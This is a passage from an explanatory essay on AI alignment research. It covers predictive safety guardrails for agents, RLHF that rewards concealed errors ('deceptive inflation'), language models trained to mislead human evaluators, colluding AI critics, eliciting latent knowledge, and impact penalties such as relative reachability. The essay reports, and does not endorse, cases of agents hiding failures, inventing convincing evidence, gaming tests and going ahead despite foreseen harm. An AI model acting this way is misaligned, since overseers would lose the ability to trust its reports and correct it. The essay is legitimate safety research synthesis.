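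The recommender is more like the large trader than the Diplomacy player. It chooses everything the user sees on the service and only has to predict how users respond on average. A plan to push a rival service out of business would be more like Diplomacy, because the rival would be making its own moves.

### Predicting several moves ahead

To plan further, a model has to predict a board and then predict the next board from that prediction, so errors compound. Ni and colleagues measured how much they compound by comparing five-step predictions of this kind with predictions in which the model saw the true board before each step.

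| Model and information | F1 at step 5, true board each time | F1 at step 5, own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all orders known | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol, all orders known | 96.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, only own orders known | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol, only own orders known | 86.6 | 53.9 |

When given every player's orders, the trained model could predict the game over five steps with little loss of accuracy. Without those orders, both models' predictions drifted from the actual game, because each wrong guess about an opponent became the starting point for the next guess.

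A planner must also compare an action with its alternatives. The researchers replaced one player's orders and asked the models what would change. In some cases, the new orders led to the same board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a change in 59.6% of these cases when given only that player's orders, but in 29.4% when also given the other players' orders. Without the others' orders, the model probably filled in different ones for each version and attributed the resulting difference to the player's own action. GPT-6-Sol, which was not trained on the game, made this error more often with the extra information, predicting a change in 40.4% of these cases when given only that player's orders and in 83.3% when given everyone's.

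These errors also affect plans. In another experiment, an agent played ten phases against six copies of DipNet, a program that imitates human players. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the cities and regions that decide the game) as it had at the start. When it planned using a language model to simulate its opponents, its plans succeeded more often in the simulation than in the real game. They also succeeded far less often than plans made with the real game engine.

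The agent then chose among up to ten possible sets of orders by predicting the result of each. When the model had the opponents' orders, this worked almost as well as testing each option in the engine. Without them, having more options brought almost no actual gain, although the predicted gain kept rising. This happened because the agent kept picking orders that the model overrated, as planners choosing among noisy estimates tend to do.

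DipNet always gives the same orders in the same position, so its moves were predictable in principle. But the language models had learned from human games, not DipNet's, and they might do better against an opponent whose games they had learned from. The experiments don't show how the models would do against people who adapt to them.

### Predicting risk

Some developers want to use prediction as a safeguard. Before an agent acts, a world model predicts the consequences, and the system warns the agent or blocks the action if the predicted consequences are bad. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such safeguards in two environments. In HarnessAudit, agents do office-style work on a computer, with rules about which tools and information they may use. In IS-Bench, they do household tasks with hazards in a simulated home.

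One of their experiments tested the forecasts alone, using recordings of agents at work. Seven models had to predict whether the next action, or a specific later one, would break a safety rule. They predicted up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household ones. In one example, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, and then publishes a version containing people's personal details. To catch this violation at the first action, a model has to foresee the publication two actions later.

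Several models caught a much smaller share of violations after the first action, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because violations are rare. If ten actions in a hundred break a rule, a model that calls every action safe is 90% accurate but catches no violations. Some models recovered at later steps, and one designed to simulate agents' environments was comparatively steady.

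The drop does not show that the models misunderstood the consequences of actions, because the correct answer depended on what the recorded agent did next. A model could know that publishing personal details breaks the rules and still fail to guess that the agent would publish them. As in Diplomacy, much of the difficulty may be in predicting what a decision-maker will do. A safeguard could avoid some of this difficulty by checking again before every action, as the researchers did when they used these forecasts with live agents.

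### Having a forecast and using it

In the live tests, four models worked under three conditions. In the first, they received no forecasts. In the second, they could request a forecast but didn't have to follow it. In the third, the system checked each eligible action they proposed and sent it back for revision if the forecast was bad.

The table compares the first and third conditions. The rule-keeping and completion scores are for office tasks and run from 0 to 100. Safe success is the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with every safety check confirmed.

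| Model | Rule-keeping | Completion | Safe success at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Blocking bad forecasts improved rule-keeping for all four models in office tasks, though they usually completed somewhat less work. In household tasks, it helped only Gemini. The average office task used about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with compulsory checks, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks used 3.2 times as many tokens with compulsory checks as without forecasts.

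Forecasts had less effect when they were optional. In the office tasks, the models asked for one in 25% to 47% of runs, and then changed their next action about nine times out of ten. But the changes rarely turned an unsafe action into a safe one. The rate was at most 20%, and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra. In some recordings, an agent had already prepared an action, received a forecast of no risk, and went ahead without checking anything else.

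Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by replacing the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's rule-keeping by 3.5 points and lowered its completion by 10.5. The system still blocked actions based on the original risk judgments, so the agent lost only the reason. Without a reason, it probably had more trouble finding an acceptable alternative and got less done.

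Reversing the system's judgment is a stronger test, since the system then blocks actions it considers safe and allows those it considers dangerous. With the judgment reversed, rule-keeping rose to 90.1, the highest score in the comparison, while completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score is evidence of foresight only if the agent also finishes its work.

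In a last variation, the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual result of each proposed action, which they obtained by carrying it out in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for rule-keeping, slightly below the 85.1 it had reached with ordinary forecasts. Knowing exactly what the next step would do did not help, because a sequence can go wrong even when each step looks acceptable. The recommender would pass the same kind of check at first, since testing one sensational item on a perfect copy of the user would show 0.4 clicks and no change in taste. A safeguard would have to predict three rounds ahead, or take the first two items into account when evaluating the third.

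An earlier experiment tested whether models with access to forecasts could benefit from them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that can process images an optional simulator for games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so the models could see what any action would do before taking it.

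Most agents did not benefit from the simulator. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its average success rate went from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and fell from 35% to 27%. Some agents simulated the same options repeatedly without acting. Others used it to confirm a plan they had already chosen, without trying an alternative. When simulation was compulsory, average success fell in every kind of task. Agents that simulated more often were also less likely to succeed, although harder tasks could have led to both more simulation and more failure.

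There were exceptions. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% in Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling through the ice. It also improved in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, but only from 6% to 14%. Poor foresight can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable because a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out.

GPT-5 was the newest of the nine models and has several successors, so these results do not measure what current systems can do. Qian and colleagues' explanation, which may remain relevant for longer, is that nobody had trained these agents to decide when to simulate, what to try, or how to act on the result. AlphaZero's designers built it to choose moves by looking ahead, whereas these models had only instructions and a few demonstrations. Qian and colleagues propose training agents to use simulators through trial and error, with rewards for informative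 questions. If that works, it could close the gap between having a forecast and using it, even if the forecasts did not improve.

### Finishing the task

In the same experiments, agents did much better at carrying out tasks. Without forecasts, the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested completed between 78% and 99% of the household tasks. Yet the researchers could confirm that a task was both completed and safe in only 20% to 28% of cases. Some safety checks were inconclusive and counted against the agents, but excluding those cases raises the range only to 23% to 34%. Agents can evidently complete tasks reliably while causing or risking harm along the way.

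Agents sometimes foresee a risk of such harm and proceed anyway. In one recording, an agent without forecasts was arranging a group reservation. It noted that waiting for the provider to clarify a point would be safer, then authorised the booking before getting an answer. In another, an agent turned off a fan before cleaning it, with no outside warning. Both had foreseen a risk, but only the second acted to avoid it. A completion rate can't distinguish an agent that fails to foresee harm from one that foresees it and continues.

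Finishing a long task does not require much foresight either. In Diplomacy, DipNet succeeded in 61.0% of its ten-phase games by choosing the orders a human player would probably have chosen, without predicting later board positions. A long series of short forecasts can also look like long-range planning. The company FutureSearch lets an AI system bet on a prediction market wherever its forecast differs from the market price, and Hindustan Times reports that a portfolio of $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. Even years of such gains would show only that the system was good at individual bets.

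Training a model to predict can nevertheless improve how it acts. Ni and colleagues trained a small language model to play Diplomacy by imitating an agent's successful games. After learning from 1,000 real games, it succeeded 47.5% of the time. A model that had first learned to predict boards from 320,000 examples reached 59.5% after learning from the same games, close to DipNet's rate. It did this without making predictions before each move.

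Adding simulated games to the training data also helped. A model trained on 1,000 real games and 1,000 games simulated by a language model succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for one trained on 2,000 real games. Plans from this kind of language model had proved too optimistic. Its mistakes could spoil a particular plan, but another model could still learn useful behavior from its simulated games.

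### What the results mean for the premises

The first premise was that more capable planners have world models that are more accurate and reach further ahead. The forecasting results support this for events up to a few months away that the forecaster does not influence, but nobody has tested it over years. Support is weaker where the outcome depends on other people's decisions, since larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at predicting what Diplomacy players would do.

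None of these experiments measured how many routes a better model opens, which was the subject of the second premise. They do suggest that prediction will let a planner find routes that depend mainly on its own actions and on average responses, like the recommender's, sooner than schemes that need particular rivals to make particular moves. Such schemes can do harm even when prediction is poor, because a planner that overestimates its chances will attempt plans that a better-informed one would reject, and a failed plan can still have side effects.

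The researchers measured predictions and task success, so they did not test premises three and four, which concern what training selects and what happens when a penalty blocks one route. They did not reward a system for an effect that its users would reject and then check whether the system found a way to produce that effect. They also did not look inside the networks to see whether a model anticipates consequences when nobody asks it to.

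The fifth premise was that overseers judge plans by the effects they foresee or observe. Zhao and colleagues tested automatic safeguards, which are one kind of overseer, and found that they often missed violations more than one action away. This supports the premise for automatic safeguards, but the experiment included no human overseers.

When training finds a route to a goal by trial and error, the system needs little of the ability these studies measured. The recommender with a single adjustable number could not answer a forecasting tournament's questions or predict the positions in a Diplomacy game, but training could still lead it to narrow its users' taste.

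## Whether overseers would notice

Human overseers, like automatic safeguards, can miss an effect because they don't observe it, because they observe it but don't understand it, or because it happens after they have approved the plan.

The recommender's engineers could fail in all three ways. Their dashboard doesn't show users' taste, so they don't see it narrow. If they added a chart of taste, they might read the change as a sign that users had found what they like. If they approved items one at a time, they would approve all three sensational items before the user's taste changed. An extra measurement would help with the first problem, but it can't correct a misreading or reveal a change that hasn't happened yet.

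### Feedback from a partial view

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of results and choose the better one. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce results that the reward model scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything relevant to their choice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when people see only part of it.

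In their model, a person who sees a record o of what the system did estimates its value as

V(o) = Σ P(events | o) × value(events)

The sum covers everything that could have produced the record, with each possibility weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. The person prefers record o to record o′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))), where β measures how consistently they choose the record they value more. With enough comparisons, training can recover V, which is how good the results look, but not how good they are.

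One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can install a package normally, so that any error appears in the log, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. A suppressed failure leaves the same empty log as a skipped package, so the user has to guess which happened. Suppose skipping is worth 0 points, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A user who assigns probability h to a hidden failure values the empty log at −6h. Hiding the error then earns a better rating than showing it whenever h is below about 0.83, so the assistant benefits from showing errors only if the user is very suspicious.

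Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system looks better because it makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would. They also define *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default. If the user takes the lack of a message to mean that the installation worked, the assistant learns to skip the installation. An assistant whose user suspects it of skipping the installation learns to fill the log with details the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare the second case with a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

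They assume that what people see depends only on what happened, with no random element. They then prove that if the policy that looks best is not optimal, and the optimal policy does not look best, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The recommender's engineers could make the same mistake if they rated ten-round records. Suppose they think narrowing a user's taste is as bad as losing four clicks. The sensational plan is then worth 6.8 − 4 = 2.8, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary one. But the engineers see only the 6.8 clicks. If they think narrowing has probability b of explaining the jump, they value the plan at 6.8 − 4b and prefer it unless b is above 0.45. Engineers who have never thought about taste would have a b close to 0. If their rating is the reward, narrowing increases the reward only because they overlook it, so here it is a concealed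 side effect.

One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm an account of what people could see and would have believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated human. Ordinary training led to the wrong action in all four, and the corrected training led to the right one in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same with or without suppressed errors, so no comparison in the feedback could reveal how much the user disliked the suppression. The remedy also requires an accurate account of people's beliefs, which vary from person to person.

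### When the evidence is in view

People can also miss errors when they have all the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which of two answers was right. Ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

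The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other the general preferences of people comparing chatbots. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong before and after training, and how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
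|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. On the questions with the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

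Training did not use these evaluators' ratings. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The models therefore learned to satisfy a substitute for human judgement, and real people had similar weaknesses. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

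The question-answering models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they were not simply trying less hard.

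Humans could understand these errors. People without time limits had supplied the correct answers to the questions and the full set of tests for the programs, so the evaluators mainly needed more time or better tests. The experiment shows that overseers can fail to make good use of the evidence available to them. It doesn't show how often experts with several days would miss an error by a current system, because it used models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and did not vary the evaluators' expertise or time.

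### Whether checking is easier than making

Yudkowsky claims in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell by inspection whether an AI's plan is good. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that "verification is much, much easier than generation" in almost every field of research and development. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also argues that evaluation is easier than generation, including in alignment research.

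Whether this is true depends on what checking involves. A scientist may spend a year writing a paper that another can read in an afternoon. But psychologists had to run new experiments to discover that they could not reproduce many published findings that reviewers had approved. Likewise, a plan that acts on the world may be easy to read but have effects that are hard to measure. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment were moderately hard to check, because a computer could do it automatically, but only after someone had written an average of 34 tests for each problem.

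A checker also needs to be more accurate when a planner searches for plans that will pass. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the checker approves every good plan but only 1% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful plan passes along with 900 good ones. A planner that chose among these at random would pick the harmful one about once in 900 times. But a planner that takes the plan with the highest score will pick the harmful one whenever it scores best, which may well happen if the score omits the harm, as clicks do for the recommender. Checking a plan can therefore be easier than making one and still not be reliable enough.

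Christiano suggests that developers could help people check AI proposals by searching for an AI that "raises compelling objections to other AI systems' proposals". In the recommender's case, such a critic might warn that three sensational items in a row could change what the user wants. The engineers might not have thought of this, but they could test it with a small trial. Evaluating a specific objection would be easier for people than trying to imagine every possible effect.

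Yudkowsky expects such arrangements to fail once the systems are intelligent enough to cooperate with each other. A planner might get a critic to approve its plan by offering the critic a share of the resources gained. Christiano replies that training can select critics that compete successfully, so the proposal does not depend on their good will. He argues that Yudkowsky's objection works only if the systems cooperate and training also fails to produce useful critics.

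A critic could also fail without making a deal. If training rewards objections that convince people, the critic may learn to make objections that sound better than they are, as happened with the arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Christiano tentatively thinks AI systems may be at least as good at research as at manipulating people, because developers will train them mainly for research and give them tools for it. But a recommender trained on clicks is trained to influence people.

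Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on much, including that systems trained on human judgements will learn people's errors and that people may not be able to recognise the consequences of some bad actions for years. He mainly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence that nobody will find a workable way to check. Neither text measures how much AI critics help overseers, so the dispute does not settle how much harm overseers would miss with that help.

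### The diamond in the vault

A critic helps only if it reports what it has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how to train an AI system to do this, a problem known as ELK. Latent knowledge is information the system uses but people can't observe directly.

They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It chooses what to do as follows:

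1. A predictor receives footage from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People rate the predicted footage, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage would get the highest rating.

Many of the actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted camera footage. One series of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted footage would still look fine, and people would approve the actions. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have used some information about the theft or tampering. People could avoid the mistake if they could get that information by asking whether the diamond is still there.

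To make this possible, developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They would train it on simple cases where people know what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and answers with that.

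| What happens | Is the diamond there? Direct translator | Is the diamond there? Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training data because people can't label it correctly. Both reporters get a perfect score in training when the labels are correct, so overseers can't use the score to tell them apart. When the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

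### Why better training data may not be enough

One way to catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer is to find cases in which the observers are wrong but someone else knows the truth. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues point out that training could then produce a better human simulator, one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would pass the new test but still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

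Developers could then use AI assistants to improve people's understanding, hoping that people would eventually understand everything the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. If so, people could never catch up with the predictor using comparable resources. A reporter that imitated the best-informed human observer would still fail wherever the predictor used something that observer did not understand.

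Overseers could also add more cameras, perhaps arranged to watch one another. Christiano and colleagues support using independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them all. They also think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they found one plausible way for it to fail, without estimating how likely that failure was. A method that fails in one imagined vault might still work in most real systems, and they write that a direct translator seems a plausible result of the simplest training method.

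### A proof about feedback

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on ELK within a year. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem more precise but does not solve it. The paper describes ELK with causal influence diagrams, which were also used to show whether the recommender had a control incentive.

They distinguish an honest answer from a true one. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

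P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

The probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world, so an honest answer is its best guess and may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. This suggests that developers could train an AI to be honest by rewarding true answers.

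Two further results show why this may fail. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible training reward is dishonest, because it gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may produce either an honest AI or one that imitates the evaluator. Both earn the same training reward, so a method that selects only for reward can't guarantee the honest one.

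One of their examples is an AI trained to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from an engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI could have learned to predict either whether a program is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. The difference appears only when the AI judges a program with an error too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how often training would produce a dishonest system. Real training methods may also favor some solutions over others. If the direct translator were simpler than the human simulator, for example, training might tend to find it. Christiano suspects that training could instead favor the human simulator, because a system that understands the world already has a model of people and can easily reuse it to predict their answers.

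Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. This assumption leaves out a difficulty raised in the original ELK report, that an advanced predictor might have nothing in its model that corresponds to "diamond". Friedl and colleagues' results also apply to systems that only answer questions, including Scientist AI, a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that would be honest by design.

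The theorem concerns feedback on behaviour, so it might not apply to feedback based on a network's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such feedback in training, and they cite recent work that trains language models to explain another model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues got mixed results with an earlier, simpler method called a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

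Yudkowsky adds in *AGI Ruin* that training a system against such a detector selects partly for bad reasoning that the detector misses. Developers could keep the detector out of training and use it only as a final test. But if they retrain the system each time it fails the test, they still select for systems that pass it.

### Judging after the consequences

Overseers could also wait to see what happens before giving feedback, an approach called *hindsight feedback*. This helps with effects that come too late for immediate feedback, but only if the overseers can see the relevant effects when they look. The table shows which recommender plan the engineers would prefer, again assuming that they count a narrowed taste as a loss of four clicks. Each cell gives the ordinary plan's value, then the sensational plan's.

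| What the engineers see | Judging after round 3 | Judging after round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | Ordinary (1.5 against 1.2) | Sensational (5.0 against 6.8) |
| Clicks and taste | Ordinary (1.5 against −2.8) | Ordinary (5.0 against 2.8) |

The engineers judge worse after waiting if they see only clicks, because the narrowing has had time to increase clicks. If they can also see taste, they prefer the ordinary plan at both points.

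Waiting is often impractical, so developers could show people a simulation of the consequences instead. The engineers might see what a model predicts for the next ten rounds and then rate the plan. Similarly, people in the vault example rate predicted footage before the system acts, but they see only what reaches the camera. Overseers using simulated hindsight can therefore still miss an effect that would otherwise have come too late, because the simulation doesn't show it. To prevent this, the simulation has to show the variables that matter and predict them accurately. For example, nothing in the training of a simulator that only predicts clicks would lead it to show taste.

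Some effects may also be too distant or strange for people to judge even in hindsight. Christiano warns that by the time an action's consequences become visible, the world may have become too complex for people to tell whether those consequences are good. The problem was much simpler in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where asking the simulated users again a month later might have helped, unless the advice had also changed their standards.

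### Adding taste to the dashboard

Measuring users' taste would solve part of the problem with the recommender. The engineers would see that taste narrows after three sensational items in a row and could stop the recommender from showing that sequence to anyone else. But the first users' taste would already have narrowed permanently. A trial on a small group would limit this harm, and a forecast of taste might prevent it.

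Displaying the measure does not change the recommender's incentive, because clicks are still the reward. To make the ordinary plan better over a horizon of T rounds, the engineers would have to subtract a penalty of more than 0.3T − 1.2 clicks whenever taste narrows. This threshold is 1.8 clicks at ten rounds and 13.8 at fifty, so a fixed penalty that works at one horizon can fail at a longer one. If the measure detects only half of the cases, the penalty has to be twice as large.

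The measure also has to track users' taste. Clicks are a poor guide to it because, as Lang and colleagues note about recommenders, users can't give feedback on what the system doesn't show them. A user who never clicks on documentaries may have lost interest in them or may never see any. The engineers could find out which by occasionally offering a random selection. But if they measured taste only by the variety of a user's clicks, training could favour a recommender that mixes in a few popular documentaries while narrowing the user's taste in other ways.

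A survey avoids some of these problems, but users whose taste has narrowed may say they are happy with what they see. The engineers would need to know what those users wanted before their taste narrowed. They would then have to decide whether the earlier or the later preference should count, which they can't settle by collecting more data.

The engineers can add a measure of taste to the dashboard because someone thought of it. If sensational items also make people sleep less or argue more with their families, the new dashboard will not show those effects.

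## How impact measures penalise side effects

The engineers could keep adding charts to the dashboard, one for sleep and another for family arguments, and subtract a penalty for each kind of harm, but they would never know when the list was complete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* compares this difficulty to the *frame problem*, an old puzzle in AI research about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. Moving a box changes its location, but not the colour of the walls or the number of chairs next door. A list of forbidden effects would likewise have to cover everything that ought to stay the same.

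An *impact measure* replaces the list with one penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state that the action led to, and s′ is the baseline state with which the designer compares s. The deviation d measures how much s differs from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer still has to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation, but doesn't have to specify individual side effects, such as breaking a vase.

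A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes however much people wanted them. Suppose that breaking the eggs and breaking a vase each count as a deviation of 1, and that β is 5, so each carries a penalty of 5. If the omelette earns 50 and a shortcut through the vase saves 1, the agent breaks the eggs and walks round the vase.

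### Three baselines

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds in which these choices lead to different behaviour. In one, the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The starting-state baseline works well here because the vase was whole at the start and the task is to keep it whole.

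The same baseline causes a problem if we replace the vase with a dish of sushi, put a hungry customer at the end of the belt, and ask the agent only to walk to a goal. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty for something it did not do. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Preventing changes that other people or natural processes would cause is called *interference*.

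The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a new problem with the vase, which would have broken if the agent had done nothing. After rescuing the vase, the agent incurs a penalty at every step that the vase stays whole. It scores highest by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back to be smashed. This behaviour is called *offsetting*, where the agent undoes the benefit of its own task to bring the world closer to the baseline.

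With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, when it receives the reward. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in both the real state and the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To detect damage that occurs several steps after an action, researchers combine this baseline with inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent then did nothing.

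Doing nothing is not always harmless, however. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too. In a similar example from Wainwright and Eckersley, the agent might take its hands off the wheel because this seems the least disruptive choice. For some systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. A recommender could show a blank screen, a random item or whatever the previous version of the service would have shown.

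### Counting the states that remain reachable

One simple deviation measure is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline. It has its maximum value, 1, after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If a task requires an irreversible change, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent then gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

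Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the agent is already in x and falls with the number of steps it needs to get there. Without discounting, it is the chance that the agent can ever reach x. The measure averages how much harder each state has become to reach, and ignores gains in reachability.

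We can work out one penalty by hand in a grid of six cells:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. While the vase is whole, the agent can be in any of the other five cells. Once it is broken, the agent can be in any of the six. That makes 11 states, and all of them are reachable from the start. If the agent walks into the vase, only the six with a broken vase remain reachable. Without discounting, the deviation is therefore

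(11 − 6)/11 = 5/11, or about 0.45

The detour round the vase takes four moves instead of the shortcut's two and causes no deviation. If every move reduces the reward by 1, the two extra moves reduce it by 2. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for the broken vase applies after each move of the shortcut, so the detour is better when β is above 2.2. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only once, so β must be above 4.4 for the detour to be better.

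Relative reachability penalises breaking two vases more than breaking one, but the penalty does not grow in proportion to the damage. In a room with many vases, breaking the first makes half of the possible combinations of whole and broken vases unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so in a room of a hundred vases, breaking the other ninety would add almost nothing to the penalty. The formula also weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving them different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

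The recommender has four relevant states: the user has ordinary taste and has just seen zero, one or two sensational items in a row, or the user's taste has narrowed. Narrowing makes the first three states unreachable, so the deviation is 3/4. Suppose doing nothing means showing an ordinary item. Under the stepwise baseline, the recommender is penalised once, and β has to exceed 2.4 to prevent narrowing at a horizon of ten rounds and 18.4 at fifty. Under the inaction baseline, it is penalised in every round after the taste narrows, and a β of 0.4 is enough at any horizon. The repeated penalty that encourages offsetting helps here, because the narrowing is permanent and its benefit to the recommender keeps growing.

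The engineers don't have to forbid changes in taste for the penalty to work, but the program's description of the world must include taste. If it covered only what is on the screen, every state it described would be as reachable as before, and the program would apply no penalty.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will make mistakes in the reward and correct them later. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before then, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue other objectives, since one of them may be the right one.

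Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary rewards that the agent never tries to earn. For each one, it estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most the agent could earn from then on if it took action a in state s and then did its best to collect auxiliary reward i. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

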